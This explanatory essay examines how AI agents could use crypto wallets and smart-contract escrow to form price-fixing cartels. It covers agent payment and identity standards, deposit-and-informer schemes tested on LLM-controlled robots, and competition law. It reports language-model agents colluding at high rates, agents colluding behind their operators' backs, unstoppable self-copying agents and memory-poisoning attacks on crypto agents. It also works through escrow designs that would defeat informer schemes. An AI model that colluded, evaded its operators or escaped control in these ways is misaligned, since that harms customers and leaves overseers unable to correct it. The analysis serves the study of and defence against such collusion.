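The contract experiments show that language models can agree on binding terms and profit from them, and the secret-tools experiment shows that many will join an alliance against outsiders. Neither shows that models would use binding contracts to form such an alliance. An agent risks no money by accepting a message channel in a game, whereas a cartel's escrow would require it to lock up its owner's money. An agent that refused an openly unfair offer might still sign a contract described only as a "price stability agreement", but nobody seems to have tested this.

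Enforcement was also much easier in the simulators than it would be on a blockchain, because the simulators had access to every move, could make payments at once and could reduce a player's score to zero. To reproduce the chip contract, a smart contract would have to hold the promised chips from the start, or take a deposit large enough to replace the zero-score penalty, which could take about 70 points from a player. It would also face the problems described earlier, such as missing evidence about actions outside the blockchain and block producers who delay a transaction for a bribe.

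A direct test could let the two sellers design and propose a deposit contract on a test blockchain, with simulated customers who lose money when prices rise. Researchers could vary how the prompt describes the contract and occasionally send one seller an order large enough to make cheating worthwhile. This would show whether the sellers chose to collude, whether they set the deposit high enough to deter cheating, and whether the contract kept prices high when a promise alone would not.

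## AI agents with crypto wallets

That experiment would need agents that can hold money and lock it in a contract, and such agents already exist on public blockchains. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) reports that the exchange Coinbase announced a transaction between AI agents with their own wallets in the summer of 2024. A wallet is software that holds the secret keys to a blockchain account and signs its transactions. Developers have since written standards that let agents pay, find and hire one another. The recorded activity is large, but little of it is clearly trade between independent agents.

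### How agents pay

The payment protocol x402 is named after a long-neglected web status code, 402 "Payment Required". When an agent requests something that costs money, such as a data file, the website replies with the code and its payment terms. The agent signs an authorization to transfer the money, usually in USDC, a stablecoin that the company Circle issues and keeps worth one dollar. A third party called a facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. The website then delivers the file.

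The protocol does not hold the payment until delivery, so a website can take the money and deliver nothing. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists this gap between payment and service among the main open problems. An owner can program the agent's wallet to limit how much it spends, how often, and which contracts it uses. These limits do not help if someone tricks the agent into making a payment within the limits.

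*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth 44.1 million dollars in total, or about 32 cents each on average. Tracing the money showed that in 21 per cent of the payments, it returned to the same account or circulated in a closed loop. Another 64 per cent stayed within a group of linked accounts, and only 15 per cent reached anyone else.

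Some of the internal payments may be a platform's ordinary bookkeeping rather than attempts to inflate the figures. But inflating them is cheap, since Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the entire count for about $356,000 in transaction fees, which the facilitators pay. They put the value of independent purchases between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount that demonstrably reached a service in the main public catalogue.

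Claims about trading agents need similar caution. The Defiant describes a study of more than 1,900 projects by the research consortium IC3. Most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that an AI was making the trades.

### How agents identify themselves

An agent that wants to hire another needs a way to find and judge it. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for Ethereum, proposes three public registries for this purpose: one for identities, one for customers' feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work. In the deployed version, each identity is a token that points to a file describing the agent's services. The owner can sell the token or change the model behind it.

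The identity and feedback registries opened in early 2026. By 13 May they listed more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*). Only roughly 12,000 of these had a valid file and a working service: 3 per cent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base. The third registry was not yet in use.

Xiong and colleagues judged that between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, were coordinated fake accounts. Without those accounts' reviews, 87 per cent of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback. Fabricating or destroying a reputation costs a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. A seller that undercut its cartel could therefore return under a new name and buy good reviews, so colluders who meet through these registries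 would find deposits more useful than ratings.

### One escrowed job

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow between agents. BlockEden.xyz's company blog (2026) reports that versions were running on BNB Chain and Arbitrum by early April 2026. There seems to be no independent count of the jobs that have used the standard.

Suppose a shop's AI agent hires a writer's AI agent to produce product descriptions for $20. The table lists the steps of the job and who could still intervene at each one.

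| What happens | Who could intervene |
|---|---|
| The shop's agent creates a job, naming the writer, an evaluator and a deadline of noon on Friday | The shop's owner or hosting company can switch the agent off |
| The writer's agent sets the price at 20 dollars | The writer's owner can do the same |
| The shop's agent pays 20 USDC into the contract | A company that holds the wallet's keys can refuse to sign, or a spending limit can block the payment |
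| The writer's agent submits a short fingerprint of the finished text | The writer's owner can prevent delivery |
| The evaluator approves the work and the contract pays the writer | The evaluator can reject the work, an administrator can change the contract, and Circle can freeze the money |
| The writer's owner exchanges the USDC for dollars in a bank | The exchange can demand identification or refuse |

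Block producers can also delay any of the transactions, as in the earlier examples.

The evaluator has the most power over the outcome. It can be a person, a company, another agent or a smart contract, and the standard provides no appeal against its decision. The client can also be the evaluator, in which case the shop's agent could read the text, reject it and take the 20 dollars back. If the evaluator does nothing, anyone can trigger a refund to the shop after noon on Friday, so the writer can go unpaid despite delivering on time. The deadline does prevent the money from being locked up forever, which could happen in the Vyper escrow contract.

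Language models are already judging work in tests. In the draft's discussion thread, *ERC-8183: Agentic Commerce*, a developer describes an evaluator that had Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek review a piece of work. Two models approved it and one found the evidence insufficient. The resulting score of 0.667 was below the developer's threshold, so the evaluator rejected the job.

Circle's power is different because it does not depend on the job's terms. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a broader survey by IC3, that Circle and its competitor Tether can freeze their coins and do so when authorities enforcing sanctions ask. The draft's sample contract holds the money for all its jobs at one address, so freezing that address would stop them all.

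### Two jobs that make a cartel

The standard takes no deposit from the provider, so punishing a seller for undercutting requires two jobs. Suppose seller A hires seller B for 6 dollars to keep B's price high until Friday, and B hires A on the same terms. Both jobs name the same evaluator, a smart contract that checks the prices and approves each job only if the seller hired for it kept its price high.

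If both prices stay high, the two payments cancel out and each seller earns 10, as in the first section. If A undercuts alone, it earns 15 from its customers but pays B the 6 dollars and receives nothing, so A ends up with 9 and B with 8. If both undercut, both get their money back and earn 5. These results are the same as in the original deposit scheme with D = 6. Neither seller takes a risk by paying first, because the evaluator can reject the first job if nobody funds the second.

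Nobody appears to have reported such a use. On the blockchain it would look like two businesses buying services from each other, although anyone who read the evaluator's code would see that it checks prices.

If the sellers trade on ordinary websites, the evaluator needs an oracle. Allen and colleagues warn that language models could fill this role for criminal contracts, because a model can read a news report and decide whether somebody has carried out a crime that the contract pays for. Checking a shop's price would be much easier for a model than judging a crime. Allen and colleagues suggest that oracle services should refuse requests that serve a harmful contract, but a service would need to see the contract to recognize such a request, because a question about the price of a pair of shoes looks harmless on its own. The sellers could also use an oracle service without such safeguards.

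The sellers would also depend on Circle not freezing their deposits. If it froze them before Friday, keeping to the agreement would no longer get a seller its 6 dollars back, so each seller would once again gain by undercutting, unless it expected the money to be released later. The sellers could deposit ether instead, which no company can freeze, but its price changes. The deposit must be worth more than 5 dollars to deter cheating, so one worth 6 dollars on Monday would stop working if ether fell by a sixth. A larger deposit would allow for such falls.

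### Agents that nobody can stop

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency makes agents dangerous in ways that bank accounts do not. Banks can identify a customer, block a payment and often reverse it. In their example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The example illustrates three dangers they name: nobody can remove the contract (autonomy), investigators may be unable to connect it to the agent (anonymity), and the agent can use the proceeds to hire accomplices through contracts that pay automatically (automaticity).

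Automaticity matters most for collusion, because it lets criminals work together without trusting each other. Marino and Juels give the examples of bribes, stolen passwords and contract killings, but the same reasoning applies to two colluding sellers.

Their case is weaker where it relies on blockchain money being beyond anyone's control. They write that accounts "can never be frozen", yet later propose that stablecoin issuers use their freezing powers to demand human approval for unusual transactions. Most agent payments use stablecoins, so most of the money in question can be frozen. Their other proposals include spending limits, extra signatures, monitoring, and kill switches for contracts that agents create. A kill switch would make a contract less useful to a cartel, since whoever held it could release both sellers from the deal.

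Allen and colleagues also warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself. They cite experiments in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In other tests, models could rent servers and write self-spreading programs but could not complete the whole process on outside infrastructure, where identity checks were a particular obstacle. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) treats systems that acquire and spend their own resources as a new class of AI. Juels co-edited the IC3 survey, so it is not an independent check on Marino and Juels.

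The same survey argues that a wallet does not make an agent independent. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking a person each time, but the operator can still switch off the servers the agent runs on. Agents can also make automatic payments through ordinary financial systems. The University of Bern's (2026) announcement of the survey named collusion between autonomous agents among the risks of AI trading. The survey's main evidence for this risk is Dou and colleagues' simulation, in which the traders had no contracts.

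A cartel can work even if owners can stop their agents, because only the contract has to keep running. If A's owner discovers the deal and orders a lower price, the owner still loses the 6 dollars. The deposit binds the owner as well as the agent, even though the owner may never have agreed to it. An honest owner could accept a 6-dollar loss, but a larger deposit could make it expensive to end the collusion.

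*Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 paper led by Nenad Tomašev of Google DeepMind, gives more weight to the benefits of agent markets. Agents could coordinate faster and on a larger scale than people can, for example to bid for scarce resources on their users' behalf or work towards a shared public goal. The paper also warns that an agent economy closely tied to the human one is already emerging, so failures in one could spread to the other, and it asks designers to decide how separate the two should be. A designer who controls that boundary could cut off a cartel's deposits, but could also abuse that control, which is the kind of central power that blockchains were meant to avoid.

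### Can an agent tell that an escrow is real?

An agent sees only what its operator's software shows it, so the sellers' agents might not know what the contract holds, although the example has so far assumed that they do. Developers routinely run private copies of blockchains with invented balances, and an operator could connect its agent to one. The agent would see a partner, a contract and a deposit of 6 dollars, none of which existed.

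Ethereum's validators sign real blocks, so a program with a list of the current validators can detect a forged block. But a language model cannot realistically check the signatures without running such a program, and the operator controls what the program returns.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor, would help. It runs code, hides the data and produces a certificate showing which code it ran. If the agent and its checking program both ran inside a TEE, the operator could not alter the result. The operator could still withhold recent blocks, so that the agent would see a deposit as still in place after the partner had withdrawn it. To check that the data were recent, the agent could send a random number to the blockchain and wait for it to appear in a signed block.

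Restarting is harder to detect. Allen and colleagues explain that whoever runs the machine can interrupt a TEE, restore an earlier state and give it different inputs. An operator could let its agent respond to an offer, erase the response and try other offers until it got the answer it wanted. A record shared among several machines, such as a blockchain, can prevent this. But the survey cites research showing that designers often connect TEEs to blockchains incorrectly, and that a correct connection can slow the system considerably.

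Doubt about whether an escrow is real could discourage an agent from colluding behind its operator's back. Suppose the agent gains 5 from a real cartel but loses 20 if the offer turns out to be the operator's test. It should refuse if the chance of a test is above one in five, which gives operators a reason to run such tests. The tests don't protect customers if the operator itself wants the cartel, because that operator will show its agent that the escrow is real.

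A TEE can also help one agent check another. The TEE's certificate identifies the other agent's code, but this is of little use if the code is secret. Allen and colleagues describe a method in which a language model inside a TEE inspects the secret code and publishes a verdict tied to it. They leave open whether someone could write code that passes the inspection but misbehaves later. Two sellers with a sound deposit contract would not need the inspection.

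### Is the contract sound?

A real contract can still be a bad one, and an agent would have to notice the problems in its code before trusting it. In the sample code in ERC-8183, an administrator can replace the code at any time, including while the contract holds money. The administrator can also raise the platform's fee to 100 per cent after the writer has delivered the text, and so take the entire payment.

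The sample code also omits the standard's requirement that the client state the price it expects when it pays. Instead, the code charges whatever price the provider set last. If the shop's agent has allowed the contract to withdraw up to $500, the writer's agent can raise the price from $20 to $500 just before the payment goes through. If an evaluator then approves the text, the full $500 is released from escrow.

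Optional add-ons called hooks create another trap. The client chooses a hook when it creates the job, and the contract runs the hook before and after most steps. A hook can block approval until the deadline passes, after which the client gets a refund. The standard advises clients to check their hooks carefully, but in this case the provider would lose the payment.

Anyone who reads the code closely can see these faults. Others are harder to find, but AI is getting better at finding them. Allen and colleagues report a test in which an AI system, using general-purpose models with no special training for the task, designed attacks that would have taken more than $4.6 million from a set of smart contracts. Their survey also cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which found and exploited previously unknown software flaws by itself.

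Attackers can also target the agent instead of the contract. The IC3 survey describes experiments on ElizaOS, a popular framework for agents that manage cryptocurrency. Researchers planted false information in an agent's memory, which caused it to send money to the wrong place. An agent can be vulnerable to this attack even if it reads contracts carefully.

Two sellers could use the same AI tools to test their escrow before putting money into it. But a search can miss flaws, as Allen and colleagues point out, and an attacker needs to find only one. A deposit of 6 dollars is hardly worth stealing. A standard contract that holds deposits from thousands of users is a much better target, although more people will also have checked its code. If someone stole a cartel's deposits, the sellers could not report the theft without revealing what the money was for.

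Formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has a given property, can give stronger assurance than searching for flaws. It could show, for example, that the contract returns both deposits whenever both sellers keep to the agreed price. The sellers would still have to think of every property that matters, and the proof would not rule out an oracle reporting the wrong price.

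## Deposits and rewards for agents that report collusion

The wallets and contracts that could help agents collude can also help an operator stop them. The operator takes a deposit from each agent and offers the money as a reward to the first colluder that reports the others, much as the Traitor's contract from Dong and colleagues did with two cloud providers. In *Breaking the Secret*, Qi Liu, Xiaohui Chen and colleagues apply the idea to robots controlled by language models. Self-driving vehicles might, for example, occupy key lanes together to hold up a competitor. Such collusion is hard to detect from outside, because a robot arm that misses its target may be sabotaging the task or may have let an object slip by accident.

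### How an informer gets paid

Each robot locks an honesty deposit, D, in a smart contract. It gets the money back when it leaves the system, unless the system's manager finds that it colluded. If n robots collude and one of them reports the plot, the informer receives the others' deposits:

reward = (n − 1) × D

With three colluders and deposits of 2,000, the reward is 4,000.

Liu and colleagues set the deposit by comparing this reward with what a colluder earns. Suppose N robots share M tasks equally and make a profit of u on each. A colluding robot obtains S extra tasks and also skips the work on k tasks, which saves it a cost of c each time. Reporting pays at least as much as colluding if

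D ≥ [(M/N + S)u + kc] / (n − 1).

In the worst case that Liu and colleagues consider, two colluders take all M tasks, each with a profit of u, so the deposit D must be at least Mu/2. With 100 tasks and a profit of 10 on each, that is 500. But this figure leaves out the money colluders save by skipping the work. If each task costs 20 to perform and the two colluders skip them all, each makes 1,500, and a deposit of 500 is too small. The condition is also stricter than necessary in one respect, because an informer keeps its ordinary income, so the reward only has to exceed what colluding would have added.

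A report by one of three colluders goes through five steps:

1. The informer sends the manager an encrypted message with the number of colluders and a new, anonymous blockchain address. It signs with a ring signature, which proves that a member of a group signed the message without revealing which one.
2. The manager creates a contract for the report and pays in 6,000, one deposit for each colluder. The informer adds a reporting deposit of 2,000 from its anonymous address.
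3. The informer names the colluders and describes the plan.
4. The manager watches whether they carry it out.
5. If they do, the contract pays 8,000 to the anonymous address, and the manager takes all three honesty deposits. If they don't, the manager keeps the reporting deposit.

The informer loses its honesty deposit like the others, so it looks just as guilty, but it ends up 4,000 ahead. The manager breaks even. Only the first valid report earns a reward, and only if it arrives before the plot begins to do damage. Otherwise a robot could profit from the plot and then report it.

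### False reports and abandoned plots

Suppose a robot falsely claims that it is plotting with two honest ones. It gains 4,000 if the manager believes it and loses 2,000 if not, so lying is profitable on average if it works more than one time in three. A larger deposit does not change this threshold, because it raises the reward and the penalty in the same proportion, although Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes false reports unprofitable. With n supposed colluders, including the one reporting, the manager's error rate has to stay below 1/n to make lying unprofitable, so a robot that accuses nine others needs to succeed only slightly more than one time in ten.

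Colluders can also make a true report look false. On a public blockchain, they could see the manager create a contract and put 6,000 into it. If they then call off the plan, the informer loses its 2,000. The manager has prevented the plot, but other potential informers learn that reporting is risky.

Liu and colleagues reply that the colluders' own escrow would prevent this, since any robot that abandoned the plan would forfeit its collateral to the informer. The informer's protection then depends on a contract that the colluders write, and they could easily add a clause that lets them cancel the plan together.

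### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues simulated ten robots choosing from a shared pool of tasks, with Gemini-3.1-pro-preview, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 making the robots' decisions. Without deposits, the collusion rate was 100 per cent. In the most predictable setting, it fell to zero at a deposit of 1,000 for Gemini and 2,000 for DeepSeek. When the team made the models' choices moderately random, DeepSeek's rate fell below 5 per cent only at 2,500. With high randomness, the rates for all three models came close to zero only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000. Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of at least 2,000.

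They also removed parts of the scheme to see which ones mattered. At a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose from 63 to 85 per cent when informers were not anonymous. At a deposit of 500, ChatGPT's rate rose from 53 to 67 per cent when there was no reward for informing. Without the reward, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose again at high deposits, reaching 53 per cent at 4,000.

Liu and colleagues take the rebound as proof that fines alone cannot deter collusion for long. This does not easily explain the rebound, because a larger fine should not make collusion more attractive. It is also puzzling that a deposit of 500 without a reward cut ChatGPT's collusion rate from 100 to 67 per cent. No colluder gains by informing if there is no reward, so a rational robot would have little reason to fear the fine. The models may have reacted to the mention of a fine without working out who would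 report them.

In another set of simulations, two robots that physically blocked the others reduced the share of completed tasks from 70.5 to 62.3 per cent, and a report restored it to 70.5. These runs included an informer by design, so they don't test whether a robot would choose to report. The manager also rejected every false report, which a real manager might be unable to do. In a different scheme, robots reserved tasks for one another and the completion rate rose slightly, to as much as 73.5 per cent, so a manager could not have detected the collusion from total output alone.

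The physical test used two robot arms and a small robot car. Each arm tried to collect as many of the two red blocks as it could. Without deposits, the left arm offered the car a share of its profit for blocking the right arm, and the car started an auction between the two arms. After Liu and colleagues introduced the scheme, the models said they would not collude, and several said they were ready to report others. The paper gives no success rates for this test, so it is best read as a demonstration.

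Liu and colleagues also compare their scheme with two defences that detect an attack and then repair the damage. On one set of exam questions, an attack cut a group of models' accuracy to 43 per cent of normal, and one of these defences restored it to 84 per cent. They report 100 per cent of normal accuracy for their own scheme on all eight question sets, on the grounds that deposits prevent the attack from starting. Deposits deter only attackers who care about losing money, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme may work less well against irrational or malicious agents.

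Creating the contract costs about 94,700 units of gas, or 30 cents, and each report needs a new contract. This figure excludes the cost of services that would hide where the informer's money came from.

Fines can also work without informers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model sellers reached the most severe level of collusion in 50 per cent of runs when nobody governed them. Enforcing rules with fines reduced this to 5.6 per cent. Informers are more useful where the enforcer cannot easily see what the agents are doing, as with the robots.

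### The colluders' reply

The colluders can demand collateral from one another and take it from anyone who informs. Liu and colleagues calculate that the collateral must exceed (n − 1) × D, or 4,000 in the example. Elsewhere they require the reward to exceed the collateral plus anything else the informer loses. The two conditions cannot both hold, and the colluders choose their collateral after the manager announces the deposit. The scheme therefore depends on hiding the informer's identity, so that the colluders don't know whose collateral to take.

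A ring signature among ten agents leaves an outsider with a one in ten chance of guessing the signer. The colluders can do better because they know the informer is probably one of them. In a group of three, each colluder who did not report has only two suspects. The details of the evidence may also identify the informer, as may a payment of 2,000 from its wallet shortly before the report.

The robots could instead copy the two clouds' fourth contract, using an escrow that destroys everyone's collateral as soon as the manager punishes any of them. Suppose a robot normally earns 7,000, collusion would add 1,000, and each of the three colluders deposits 4,500 as collateral. The table shows what one colluder earns if the other two don't report.

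| Colluders' escrow | It keeps quiet | It reports and stays hidden | It reports and the others find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Takes the informer's collateral | 8,000 | 11,000 | 6,500 |
| Destroys everyone's collateral after any fine | 8,000 | 6,500 | 6,500 |

Anonymity protects the informer from the second kind of escrow but not from the third. Liu and colleagues did not test either kind.

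Kelkar and colleagues, who proved that enough collateral defeats any informer scheme, call collusion backed by such contracts "smart collusion". A contract runs only when somebody sends it a transaction, and no colluder wants to trigger the destruction of its own collateral, so they suggest that the escrow pay a small reward to any outsider who notifies it of a fine.

Reporting is also a stable outcome under the third escrow. A colluder that expects another to report does better by reporting first, because it then earns 6,500, compared with 500 if the other robot reports before it. A larger collateral lowers both figures equally, so it doesn't remove this incentive. The escrow works if the colluders trust one another to stay silent, but a rumour that one of them will report could lead the others to try to report first.

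The manager could also make this escrow more expensive by delaying its fines, because the colluders would then have to keep their collateral locked until every member had left the system with its honesty deposit. But Liu and colleagues do not reward late reports, which helps the colluders, much as the reporting deadline helped the two clouds.

*Proof of Diligence* proposes that the reward should also compensate an informer for the collateral it loses. Colluders could outweigh a fixed reward by choosing a larger collateral. But they could exploit a promise to repay any loss by setting up a large escrow that pays an informer's collateral to the other members, then having one member report and claim compensation.

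### Reporting by agreement

Because the reward for informing comes out of the colluders' own deposits, they can sometimes defeat an informer scheme more cheaply by letting one member report and making it share the reward with the others.

Kelkar and colleagues describe a scheme that gives all the deposits to an informer who reports alone. If two or more agents report, everyone loses their deposit and nobody gets a reward. Suppose three colluders each gain 1,000 from a plot and have each deposited 2,000. A lone informer receives 6,000, which is 4,000 more than its own deposit, so keeping it from reporting would take 4,000 in collateral.

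Now suppose only one colluder can prove the plot. It puts 2,500 into an escrow that pays each of the others 1,250 if anyone reports. It then reports, gaining 4,000 but losing the 2,500 in escrow. Each of the others loses 2,000 and receives 1,250 from the escrow. Counting the 1,000 that each colluder gained from the plot, the informer ends up with 2,500 and the others with 250 each, so together they keep the whole 3,000 that the plot brought in.

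Kelkar and colleagues prove that their scheme withstands collateral of up to (n − 1) × (D − V), where V is each colluder's gain. Here, the limit is about 2,000. Only the part of the deposit that exceeds the gain from colluding raises this limit.

In Liu and colleagues' scheme, too, the fines only move money from some colluders to another, so the group as a whole loses nothing. The manager could destroy part of the fines or give it to the victims, but would then need larger deposits to pay the same reward. Kelkar and colleagues calculate the deposits needed for a group of servers that jointly holds the key to a customer's cryptocurrency wallet. Suppose any six of ten servers could steal 60,000 from the wallet. Under their formulas, a deposit of slightly more than 12,000 per server is enough even if each colluder puts up 10,000 in collateral. Repaying the customer as well raises the required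 deposit to slightly more than 14,000 per server.

### Who checks the report?

Liu and colleagues assume that the manager is honest, reasoning that a dishonest one could damage the system without the robots' help. But their scheme gives the manager a reason to cheat, because it only breaks even if it accepts a true report and keeps the informer's 2,000 if it rejects it. Like the clouds' arbiter, the manager might also take a bribe from the colluders, and the smart contract would still follow its verdict.

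The manager can also order the contract to confiscate honesty deposits. With ten robots, a dishonest manager could take 20,000 in deposits by falsely accusing them of collusion. A company that owns all the robots in its warehouse has little reason to do that. Agents with different owners on an open marketplace would need much stronger assurance before handing over their deposits.

Cryptography can remove the need for a judge when agents collude by leaking a secret. Servers can split a secret into shares so that a minimum number of them must combine their shares to recover it. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) designed a version in which any illegal recovery produces a proof that a particular server took part. A smart contract can check the proof and fine that server. The method works even if the colluders use their own smart contract as a trusted go-between, as long as there is no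 large coalition whose members trust one another. The method guarantees that evidence exists, but a colluder who has the evidence must still want to submit it.

Some leaks cannot produce such evidence, as in Kelkar and colleagues' example of customers who pay servers for unrecorded access. If the servers' public record of requests hides everything about each request, nobody can prove that an answer is missing from it, because any answer might belong to any entry. A customer who could prove the servers' guilt in that case could also frame them. Recording a one-way fingerprint of each request makes a proof possible but reduces privacy somewhat.

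Even valid proof of collusion may not show who colluded. In Kelkar and colleagues' wallet example, the contract confiscates the deposits of all ten servers, including the four that may be innocent. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. Its first scheme rewards the first party to prove that it knows the secret and fines everyone else. A party that is slower than the others expects to be fined if it colludes, so it doesn't. But if malicious parties collude anyway, the innocent ones are fined too.

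Their second scheme limits which groups can recover the secret. With seven servers, for example, there are seven permitted groups of three, arranged so that any two servers share exactly one group. If two members of a group report, the contract can identify the third colluder, and the other four servers keep their money. However, the secret is easier to lose, because three missing servers can be enough to block its recovery, compared with five if any three servers can recover it. In this example, the second scheme also reliably deters collusion only if no server is malicious, while the first can tolerate one. Gong and colleagues do not consider colluders who punish informers through a contract.

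None of these methods would help Liu and colleagues' manager, because a car that blocks a robot arm does not produce a cryptographic proof of why it did so. Price-fixing through escrow would be easier to prove. If two sellers digitally sign a contract that penalises low prices, either can show it to others.

### Agents that cannot inform, and outsiders that can

An agent can report collusion only if it knows that it is colluding. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that a learning algorithm may have no internal representation of collusion to report. For example, the trading algorithms that all placed small orders because of the same learning error had no plan to reveal, so a larger reward would not have led them to report one.

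Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee that avoids this problem by protecting a seller that cuts its price, whether or not it reports anything. If the other sellers punish it with a price war, the platform makes up its lost revenue. If one of the two sellers from the first section undercuts the other, it earns 15 once, then 5 in each round of the price war instead of the 10 it would earn by colluding. If the platform adds 5 per round, the price war no longer deters it. The platform should never have to pay, because sellers that foresee this will compete from the start. But the guarantee would not be enough to break up collusion backed by the sellers' escrow, because the undercutter would still lose its deposit.

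Idowu and colleagues list other difficulties with rewarding AI informers. Agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. False or vague reports could cost more to check than they are worth. Operators can also cheaply reset or copy an agent to escape its bad record, though this doesn't avoid the cost of a new deposit.

Idowu and colleagues also suggest separate "shadow agents" that watch the others and earn rewards only for detecting collusion. A shadow agent has no collateral in the colluders' escrow, so they cannot threaten it. An escrow that destroys everyone's collateral after any fine would then harm its own members. In the example with three robots, a correct report from a shadow agent would make each robot lose its honesty deposit of 2,000 and its collateral of 4,500.

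An agent that turns down an offer to collude is in a similar position. In the physical test, the robot car heard the left arm's proposal before agreeing to anything. Colluders could try to keep their plan secret until a new member has paid its collateral, but an agent would want to know the plan before risking 4,500 on it.

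## Proving and prosecuting a cartel written in code

Even if an informer or auditor uncovers a price-fixing contract, a competition authority has to show that somebody broke the law. US and EU law prohibit competitors from agreeing on prices, but generally allow them to arrive at similar prices independently. An escrow contract should therefore be easier to prosecute than algorithms that reach the same prices by reacting to each other. Finding the contract and connecting it to a company may be much harder.

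### What counts as an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal whether or not it succeeds, but the prosecutor must prove an agreement, which the Supreme Court described in 1984 as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Parallel prices alone do not prove one, even if each seller expects the others to follow its lead.

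In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU covers agreements and "concerted practices". A concerted practice is looser than an agreement, and competitors may be engaging in one if they tell each other their pricing plans and then act on what they learn. Companies are still allowed to respond to what they see their rivals do. In 1993 the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, notes that "agreement" and "concerted practice" have no clear definitions and have caused much litigation.

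The two sellers' escrow falls under both laws because each seller paid a deposit to show that it accepted a rule that takes money from whichever seller lowers its price. The Q-learning sellers from the pricing experiments exchanged nothing but prices, so current law probably does not cover them.

The contracts in the auction attack are less clear-cut, because the leader publishes a threat and the others respond to it. But in a 1939 case about film distributors, the US Supreme Court found it enough that the distributors knew they were being invited to act together and went along. Bidders that deploy the exact contract the leader asks for do much the same. If nobody responds, the leader has only made an offer, which is not a conspiracy under Section 1. The Federal Trade Commission has pursued such invitations under a different law.

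Courts have already dealt with agreements that software carried out. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers. They had agreed on prices, and he then wrote code that set his accordingly.

A Lithuanian case is closer to a smart contract. The operator of a booking system for travel agencies announced in an internal message that it would cap online discounts at 3 per cent, and then enforced the cap in its software. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that courts could presume an agency had taken part if it knew about the message, unless it had distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it. But sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. The ruling leaves open whether a company "knows" about a message that only its AI agent has read.

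### Who answers for the agent

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court cannot fine it. The obvious alternative is to fine the company that uses it. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation can be liable under antitrust law for what its human agents do with apparent authority, even if it neither approved their actions nor benefited from them. Under EU law, a company is liable for price-fixing by its employees even if its managers knew nothing about it.

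The Court of Justice held in 2016 that a company is liable for an outside contractor's anticompetitive conduct if the contractor was really working under its direction or control, or if the company knew of the contractor's anticompetitive aims and meant to contribute to them. The company is also liable if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and was prepared to accept the risk.

An agent that a company runs itself resembles an employee, and one that it rents may be more like a contractor. Either way, an owner who gave an agent a wallet, told it to maximise profit and never checked what it signed would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable, since published experiments have shown language models charging more than the competitive price. No court seems to have decided such a case. Criminal charges against the owner would be harder to prove, because US prosecutors must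 show that a defendant knowingly joined the agreement.

Idowu and colleagues regard attribution as the main obstacle to punishing AI agents, because it is extremely difficult to identify which weights or training episodes produced the collusion. They warn that it could be unfair to penalise companies for behaviour that nobody programmed. Competition law can often avoid the technical question by holding the whole company responsible, but that does not answer the objection about fairness.

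Companies that help a cartel may also be liable. In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised a cartel's meetings but sold none of the cartel's products. An oracle service that knowingly checked prices for the sellers' escrow could be similarly liable, but a block producer that included the deposits in a block without knowing their purpose probably would not be.

### Public and private blockchains

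Schrepel follows a blockchain cartel from its formation to its end. He argues that colluders benefit from a "visibility effect" because they can see one another's transactions, which lets them prevent or correct cheating. Outsiders face an "opacity effect" because accounts are pseudonymous and a payment does not show its purpose.

The strength of each effect depends on the type of blockchain. Anyone can use a public blockchain such as Ethereum, while a private one can limit its membership and identify its members. On a public blockchain, the two effects partly cancel out because investigators can read whatever the colluders can read. A private blockchain keeps outsiders out, but an authority can order its operator to hand over the records and membership list. Its members may also be able to change the code, which makes an escrow less binding.

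Colluders can combine the two. Schrepel describes "off-chain" systems, which store confidential details elsewhere, and "sidechains", which run alongside a main blockchain. Investigators can sometimes seize an account's private key, although Schrepel claims it "cannot be seized". In 2022 US agents found private keys in files in a suspect's online account and used them to recover about 94,000 stolen bitcoin.

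### Records that help sellers watch each other

Lin William Cong and Zhiguo He modelled the visibility effect in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (2019). A seller that has sold nothing may not know whether a rival undercut it or no customers came. The computers that maintain a blockchain have to learn something about its transactions to agree on them, even if the details are encrypted. If the sellers run those computers, a seller with no sales can see whether another seller made any.

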